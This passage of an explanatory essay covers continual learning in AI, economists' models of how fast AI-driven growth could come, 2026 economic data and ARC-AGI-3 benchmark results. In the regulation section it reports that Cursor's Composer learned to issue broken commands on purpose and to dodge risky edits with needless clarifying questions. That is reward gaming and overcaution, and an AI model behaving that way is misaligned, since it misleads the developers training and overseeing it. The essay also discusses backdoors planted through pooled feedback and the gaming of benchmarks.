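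Patel's prediction about regulation follows from the same change. Many regulatory proposals assume that a company trains a model, tests it for dangers, and then releases it. If the weights change every day, the version that passed the test may soon be out of use. Patel therefore prefers monthly or quarterly inspections, and thinks it would be unwise to settle the rules now. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, often assumes weights that stay fixed.

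Cursor's experience suggests he is mostly right. The company still tests each version of Composer before release, but a five-hour update cycle leaves no time for outside experts to spend weeks examining a model. Composer also picked up bad habits from its users' feedback. Because Cursor threw out attempts that contained an invalid command, Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit by monitoring how often the model edited code.

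If a new version came out every five hours, more than 400 could appear between quarterly inspections, so inspectors would also need some kind of continuous monitoring. A test before the first release would still be worthwhile because it can find dangers present from the start.

### Secrets, privacy and poisoned data

All of this depends on customers letting developers train on their work. A firm's books contain its prices, profit margins and salaries, and a model that learned from two competitors might reveal one firm's figures to the other. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that what a system learns from one user could reach another, and they didn't measure how often this happens.

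Patel expects many firms to resist letting AI companies train on their work. He thinks the AI companies will offer discounts to customers who allow it, especially for difficult and valuable work, and perhaps withhold their best models from those who don't. Some firms may still refuse, and those with the most valuable expertise have the most to lose by sharing it, so a pool of ordinary firms' records could be very large and still lack the most useful lessons.

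Developers could try to share only general lessons. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that shared memories across users, and found that sharing was especially helpful when a user had no relevant experience. Larger pools of memories didn't necessarily improve results, and the agents still needed to know each user's requirements. One firm might want its bookkeeper to chase late payments immediately, while another might rather wait than upset an important client.

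Pooling can also make attacks more damaging. A malicious user could give misleading feedback or try to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the developer merges customers' separate copies, the damage can spread to every customer within hours instead of staying with one.

Training on large batches offers some protection, because a single user has little influence on the result. Developers could also ignore any lesson that only one user's records support. But a rare and dangerous fault might appear in only one user's records, so this precaution could discard the very cases that make it useful to run a million copies.

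## The case that growth would be gradual

Suppose developers solve the problems with pooling, and every firm can hire an AI that learns as well as its best employee. The economy could still take decades to change if some of the work can't be done any faster.

An auditing firm might spend 100 hours on each client, 80 checking the books and 20 visiting warehouses to count stock. If AI makes the checking instant, each client takes 20 hours, and the firm can serve five times as many clients if all its staff become stock counters. Better AI for checking books can't raise that number, because the checking already takes no time.

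If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, automation can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − the share automated). The limit is 5 times for 80%, 10 times for 90% and 100 times for 99%, so automating the last few tasks raises it the most.

This arithmetic limits how much output can rise, but not how quickly. A fivefold rise within ten years would mean growth of more than 17% a year, which is too fast to count as gradual. The case for slow growth therefore also needs a reason why automation would spread slowly or stall.

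### Weak links

Economists call such bottlenecks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. "But you and I are not 100 million times more productive", he adds, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

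Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Their answer is:

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. The table gives the factor by which output rises, with the auditing firm's 80% in the last row.

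| Tasks automated | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 2 | 5 | 125 |

The middle row is closest to Patel's forecast of an AI that can learn any white-collar job. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of labour income. With σ at 0.3, doing all of that work infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

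That figure is probably too low for the long run. The formula leaves the same people and machines on the remaining tasks, but the auditing firm sent its book-checkers to count stock. If all the freed workers moved to the remaining work and were just as good at it, the gain could be as much as 80%. An economy growing 2% a year takes about 30 years to gain that much. But retraining accountants as electricians or nurses takes years, and some would never be any good at the new work.

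### How fast do machines take over tasks?

These gains are calculated as if the set of automated tasks stayed fixed, but in reality it grows. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Total factor productivity is the part of output that isn't explained by having more workers and machines. Machines improve faster than people do, so a task gets cheaper every year once a machine does it.

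This estimate relies on uncertain dates for when tasks were automated. Jones and Tonetti got the dates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". With their baseline values, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

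For the future, they simulate a loop in which automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and the new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. They run it with two settings:

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Machines improve as they have in US business generally. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration.
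- **AI breaks with the past.** All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060. (No real economy could do that, so it means growth beyond what the model can describe.)

Φ measures the strength of the loop. If Φ is above 1, each round of progress causes a bigger one and growth explodes. If it's below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The historical setting has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, so growth would settle at 19% a year, but it would approach that rate so slowly that people two generations from now would hardly notice the change. The computer setting has a Φ of about 2. The historical setting gives gradual growth, but its Φ is close enough to 1 that a modest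 measurement error could mean the true value is explosive.

### Models in which growth explodes

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023. In ordinary growth models, an economy can use its output to build more machines but can't quickly make more workers. If AI can do everything a worker does, the economy can build workers too, and a larger workforce also produces more ideas. They thought it plausible that growth would reach about ten times today's rate, but didn't think anyone should be highly confident that it would.

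In GATE, an economic simulation that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, AI can perform a larger share of tasks as the computing power behind it grows. The simulated economy can invest its output in more chips, which lets AI take over more tasks and produce more output.

These models do include weak links. In GATE, for example, tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks, but Jones and Tonetti get both of their very different futures with the same σ. The two sides differ in their assumptions about whether AI will be able to do all the essential tasks, and how soon.

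In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth depends heavily on whether machines can eventually do every task. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95% raises output by a factor of about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

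Fast learners matter here because they could learn the tasks that AI can't yet do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link in which computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. An AI that learns as a junior researcher does could learn to make that decision.

Jones and Tonetti also mention harder examples, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Rewiring needs a capable robot as well as capable AI. Parents may want a person to look after their children even if a machine could do it, and no amount of learning by the AI would change that. If people spend a growing share of their income on such work, it could hold growth down long after AI has learned everything else.

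### The Goodhart Singularity

Even if nothing prevents a job from being automated, an AI may take a long time to learn it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of real ones. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself in a sealed data centre would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at the abilities they are meant to measure.

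Reed's evidence is that AI gets good at what it practises. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models, says each task is about a week's work for an engineer and targets a single failure in a leading model. AI has progressed fastest at programming because the internet has a vast amount of actual code, while for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. For example, there is no public archive of how people negotiate with investors. Claude can write well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

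Reed rejects the replies that better learners will need less data and that the work can be simulated. For many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist yet, so even a learner that needs a thousandth as much would have nothing to learn from. A simulation needs some way to tell success from failure, which is difficult even in programming. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular test. Customers are even harder to simulate, because nobody knows what real customers want until somebody offers them something.

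Reed gives an example from the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. Reed spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

All this counts against a sudden leap inside a data centre, but not against Patel's forecast. Reed cites Patel approvingly and thinks AI will eventually become superintelligent by being deployed throughout the economy. If Reed is right, releasing millions of copies is the way to get the missing data.

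The essay does add to the case for gradual growth by pointing out that real problems take time. Suppose the tax authority reviews a firm's accounts two years after the firm files them. A million copies of an AI bookkeeper can file a million sets of accounts at once, but they still have to wait two years to find out which ones were wrong. That allows five rounds of learning in a decade, however many copies there are. More copies help with rare events, like the machine fault in the previous section, but they don't shorten the wait for slow ones.

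A good learner could avoid some of this waiting. Trainee accountants learn more from a senior colleague, who looks at their work the same afternoon and explains what's wrong with it, than from tax reviews. People learn to raise money after a few attempts, even though there is no public archive of investor negotiations to study. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for present-day models, which need a lot of practice, and weaker for the learners that Patel and Sutskever have in mind. A commenter on the essay suggests that AI companies could start with industries where deployment is easy, and that what the models learn there may carry over to others.

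Reed does consider continual learning, and doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could judge which learning algorithm was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems plausible, but it's again an argument for using the system outside the data centre.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. They divide this process into four stages: inventing a method, developing useful products from it, people first using those products, and the products spreading through the economy. The later stages can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories that replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little until owners redesigned buildings, machinery and jobs around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor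 expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people, because of regulation and the need to show that a system is reliable.

The best reply is that an electric motor couldn't learn to work in an old factory. An AI bookkeeper that learns like an employee can read the firm's messages, use its outdated software and ask questions, so the owner doesn't have to redesign anything first. Byrnes makes this point by comparing such AIs to skilled immigrants. Learning on the job removes much of the cost of adoption, but it doesn't remove legal restrictions. If only a licensed accountant may sign the accounts, the client still has to wait for one to sign, however much the AI has learned about accounting.

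Another reply is that existing firms don't need to change. Reed cites David Oks's view that new, fully automated firms are more likely to replace workers than existing firms that adopt AI, and suggests that AI companies might enter industries one at a time and run them themselves. Banks, hospitals and airlines would be hard to replace this way because a newcomer needs licences and customers' trust, while an online marketing agency would be easy to replace.

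Adoption figures so far offer some support for both sides. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI, about four years after ChatGPT appeared. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, so they have been underestimating how quickly they would adopt AI. But a quarter of workplaces using AI is far from AI doing a quarter of the work, because an office where someone occasionally asks a chatbot for help with a letter counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

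### Growth and productivity in 2026

If AI were already transforming the economy, the effect should show up in output and in productivity, meaning output per hour of work. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the quarterly rate has swung between 0.1% and 4.3% since early 2025, so one good quarter is weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy.

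Much of the growth also came from building AI rather than using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the quarter. Building a data centre, like any construction, adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses it. Goldman Sachs estimates that annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a rise worth 2.1% of GDP. This spending shows that investors expect a great deal from AI, but they could be wrong.

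Productivity is the better test, and here the headline figure is also striking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over longer periods the numbers look much more ordinary:

| Period | US productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
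| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. Over the past year it fell by 0.1% in manufacturing but rose by 5.0% among non-financial corporations. If that 5.0% growth continued for several years, it would be hard to reconcile with a slow transition, but the figures don't show how much of it came from AI rather than from other things those companies did.

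The share of output that goes to workers was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this share falls towards zero if machines can eventually do every task. But one record low is weak evidence that this is happening. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7% over the year, and profits can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher prices.

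### Revenue and jobs

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than anything else in the economy. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But OpenAI's sales have stalled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. They were running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

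At these rates the two companies together earn about $118 billion a year. That's a bit under 0.4% of US GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. A sector that small can grow to several times its size before the national figures change much.

Revenue isn't a very good measure of usefulness either. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, although customers presumably got at least as much out of the models as before. OpenAI's plateau followed a disappointing new model, so it may only mean that customers preferred a competitor's model.

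The evidence on jobs is mixed. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, and estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres had risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable net effect. The layoff count leaves out jobs that firms decided not to fill, and includes cuts that companies may have blamed on AI for convenience. The construction figure is an estimate, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

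The unfilled jobs may matter more. According to a report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019, a shortfall of about 4%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

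Young workers seem to have suffered most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. This makes interest rates a less convincing explanation, because a struggling firm would probably cut both kinds of job. The pattern is also roughly what one would expect from AI that has read a great deal but doesn't learn on the job, since it can replace a graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than a veteran's experience.

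### Why the data can't settle it yet

The main difficulty is that the systems in the forecast don't exist yet. Nearly all of the 2026 figures come from the use of models with fixed weights, and Patel predicted in 2025 that such models would have a limited effect on employment, so he would also expect modest productivity growth. Modest growth is evidence against the view that existing models would already have transformed the economy.

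In Jones and Tonetti's historical setting, the two sides' forecasts, one with explosive growth and one with permanent weak links, are also indistinguishable for the next 75 years. We can tell from early data how fast automation is going, but not whether it will ever reach the last tasks.

Employers may also be putting off changes. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for recessions. If they do so again, employment figures from a growing economy will understate AI's effect. Growth figures are also subject to revision. In its second estimate for the third quarter, the government raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% and of productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. Each revision is larger than the whole acceleration that the historical setting predicts by 2075.

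The computer setting will be easier to check. Under it, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030, while US business output grew by 2.6% over the past year. If growth is still near 3% in 2030, machines in general haven't been improving as fast as computers, though fast learners that arrived in 2032 could still change that.

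## Whether AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people

Patel's forecast depends on an AI that can learn a new job about as fast as a person. Real jobs are a poor test of this because a model's training data may include a great deal about them. In March 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to avoid this problem. It consists of 135 small video games that its designers invented from scratch, and neither people nor models get instructions.

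*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must discover what each key does and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers also avoided conventions such as green meaning "go". The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The easy first level introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels build on them.

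The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, and they checked this by program length, much as Chollet's theory does. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They published 25 games as examples. The other 110 are private and harder, and they share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public games should be of limited use.

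### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. For each level it finishes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If people typically need 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as people typically need, so the lowest score for a finished level is about 4%. The model scores zero for an unfinished level.

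Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and gets stuck on the fourth scores 40%. It can earn some extra credit on a level by using fewer moves than people, but its score for the game can't exceed 100%.

Only moves in the game count. A model can write pages of reasoning between two moves at no cost to its score.

### What the human players did

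ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game. They received the same short prompt as the models, and the organisers never mentioned AI.

At least two people finished each game, which is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. On the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in only 42% of attempts (145 of 342). All 10 people who played r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

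The human number for each level is the median among players who completed it. Anyone who got stuck drops out of the calculation, so on hard levels the standard comes from the better players. (ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could set the standard for everyone. Changing this and the cap on extra credit raised scores by about half a percentage point.)

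A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would get. In July, OpenAI's researchers used the recorded games to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. Some testers might have done better with more time, since they played about nine games in a 90-minute session, and the designers allowed for games of up to about 20 minutes.

### Early failures

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 got 0.1%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring.

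ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces, which show where the models went wrong. In one game, cd82, the player must turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that dipped it by its sixth, but it never put the two facts together.

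The first level of another game, ka59, was easy enough that Opus finished it in 37 moves despite a mistaken idea of what clicking did. On the second level the mistake mattered, and Opus became more committed to its theory instead of dropping it. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often came up with the right idea, along with comparisons to Tetris, Frogger and Pong, but didn't settle on a plan.

These look like failures of learning. The models had the relevant experience but either couldn't turn it into a general rule or kept using a wrong rule after the evidence contradicted it. However, part of the trouble came from how ARC Prize ran the test.

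### What the harness threw away

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which surprised OpenAI because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that much of the confusion came from the harness, the software around the model.

ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

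Bigio and Sanders then used two settings from OpenAI's products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. The new score was within ten points of the average human tester's. Sol's official score at the time was 7.8%.

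ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple, because a harness with the right strategy built in can make a model look like a fast learner when the engineers were the ones who learned the game. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried these on the others. With a harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

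In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues took this approach much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened in the game so far, and use it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing their weights. The models already had most of the necessary abilities, but people had supplied the scientific method for using them.

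Letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves differs from giving it advice about the games. Human players also remember their plans from one move to the next.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the 55 private games reserved for commercial models and published results for two setups. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, and 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

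ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for publishing both scores. The standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since people can remember what they were thinking. The standard score is also somewhat useful, because a system that can't decide what to write down might struggle in a job that lasts for months.

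With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including with reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, it scored from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, and 35.2% with reasoning off. It may have scored about twice as high with reasoning off as at low effort because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

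Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly points out that a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses, but the title overstates the harness's role. In the standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8% about two months earlier. Sol scored only 38.3% with its reasoning retained, and that was on easier games. Astra's 62.7% is also above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average person on those easier games, which suggests that Astra outperformed the average tester even in the standard harness.

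### Other companies' models

Other leading models soon caught up. The table combines scores from *Results*, ARC Prize's running list, with the standard-harness figures that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, uses static puzzles with worked examples.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, main list | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
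| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 61.4% | 10.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 61.3% | 2.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |
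| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, in November, but Claude Fable 5.2 did better in the standard harness. The ranking of the top models depends on whether they have to manage their own notes.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solve about 80% of the still puzzles but almost none of the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% on the puzzles and 0.4% on the games. Finding a rule from examples someone else chose seems to be a different skill from deciding what to try next. The gap may instead exist because developers trained their models on many more puzzles of the older kind. The main list doesn't specify the harness either, so some of these models may have lost points for the same reason Sol did.

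Smaller models can do much better inside a system designed for the task. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The model tested its guesses with short runs of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. No weights changed in response to the test games, though Frieder had already trained one entry's weights with reinforcement learning. The result is impressive for one graphics card in nine hours, but it's weaker evidence of general learning ability than Astra's result because Frieder designed the system for these tests.

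### Astra's notes in game s5i5

In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that turn coloured mechanisms and make them longer or shorter. Only 4 of the 11 people who tried it finished all eight levels, and one more reached the last level.

On the eighth level, Astra was keeping notes in a shorthand it had made up during play. One note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and then listed the length of each mechanism. L8 is the level, and q2 is a number for the current rotation. The game doesn't name its parts, so Astra referred to them by the numbers of their colours. "8↓" presumably means that the mechanism of colour 8 was pointing down.

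Astra also recorded where the controls were. "14+=(59,11)" means that clicking the cell at (59,11) lengthens the mechanism of colour 14, and "9−=(39,4)" means that clicking the cell at (39,4) shortens the mechanism of colour 9. With that list, Astra could write a plan as a short series of operations: extend 8 to length 3, retract 10 to 2, shorten 8 to 1. To carry it out, Astra only had to look up where to click.

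In cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed the effects of single keys but never combined them into a model of the game that it could plan with, as Astra does in its notes. The notes are also short enough for Astra to carry from move to move without filling its context window. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built tools in the same way. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits the result jointly to the model and its software.

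### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize's researchers had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more exploratory moves than people do. Instead, the results were close to all-or-nothing, and a leading model that had learned a game's mechanics generally played about as efficiently as a person.

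That is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems always need far more practice than people to learn something new. Astra needed less experience inside these games than people did. But under Chollet's formula, relevant prior knowledge also lowers a learner's efficiency, so a model could need half as many moves as a person and still be the less efficient learner.

A language model learns from far more words than a child hears. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by age 15. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

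Word counts aren't a very good measure of preparation for a game without words, though. By 15, a person has also spent about 80,000 waking hours seeing and handling things, which is probably better preparation for games about moving objects than reading is. People also inherit some preparation from evolution. GPT-5.4 was also trained on an enormous amount of text and scored 0.2%, so the rapid rise in scores between March and September probably wasn't due to more text alone.

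Practice on similar games could have made the difference. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its older puzzles, deliberately or by accident. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. A developer can create such practice by asking a model to invent new puzzles, having it solve them, checking the answers automatically and training on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

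Chollet expected developers to use the same tactics on the games, though he said it would be harder and more expensive. Before the high scores came in, he told Fast Company, "I expect the same will happen with ARC-3", according to *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread. Private games with different mechanics offer some protection, because a developer has to guess what the designers will think of. But a developer could still prepare for them by training on enough invented games, and a score can't show whether it did.

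Even if Astra did have that kind of practice, the result would still be useful, because Astra, like Harlow's monkeys, would have learned how to learn one broad family of problems. It would be unclear how far that ability carries over to tax returns or litigation.

Astra also cost more than the human players. At the effort level that gave 99.9%, the 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 each. That is more than 25 times the roughly $13 per attempted game that ARC Prize paid people, before bonuses. But the gap could close quickly. At maximum effort, the adapter cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332 while raising the score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

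### ARC Prize's own verdict

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as having saturated ARC-AGI-3, with almost no room left for improvement. ARC Prize agrees that Astra met the test's standard and calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". But it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet was among those who reviewed ARC Prize's statement before publication.

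The foundation's main reservation is that the games are much tidier than the real world, because the same move in the same situation always has the same result and every level has a definite end. A new bookkeeper, by contrast, has to deal with suppliers who change their minds, and may never find out whether a decision was the best one.

ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027 and which will test whether systems can invent new ideas. It warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't be proof of AGI, which is a reason not to see the new test as moving the goalposts. One person in the forum thread had predicted that high scores would be followed by a new test, and that Chollet would say the companies had gamed the old one. ARC Prize didn't make that accusation, at least in its Astra statement.

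The complaint is partly valid as a criticism of how well the test measures Chollet's definition. ARC Prize presented fewer moves as a sign of more efficient learning and expected people to keep their lead. Now that a model has overtaken people, anyone who took the early scores as evidence that AI couldn't learn efficiently should accept the later ones as evidence that it can, at least in small and orderly worlds.

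### Learning over a series of tasks

Most people finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, but the bookkeeper's job lasts for years, and the thirtieth invoice should be easier than the first because of what the bookkeeper learned from the previous 29. Several tests from 2026 measure this kind of improvement.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built *Continual Learning Bench*, a test made up of series of related tasks in six fields, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and predicting sales. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by doing the tasks. The test has 301 tasks, according to its website (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*).

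In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews that uses unhelpful names. For example, the column "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 searches per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that remembers how the database works should do better as it goes along. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is now wrong.

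A high score alone wouldn't show learning, since a strong model might do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on every task, once with its earlier experience and once without:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without)

If an agent averages 0.2 without experience and 0.6 with it, and the best possible score is 1, its gain is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%, so experience closed half the gap to a perfect score.

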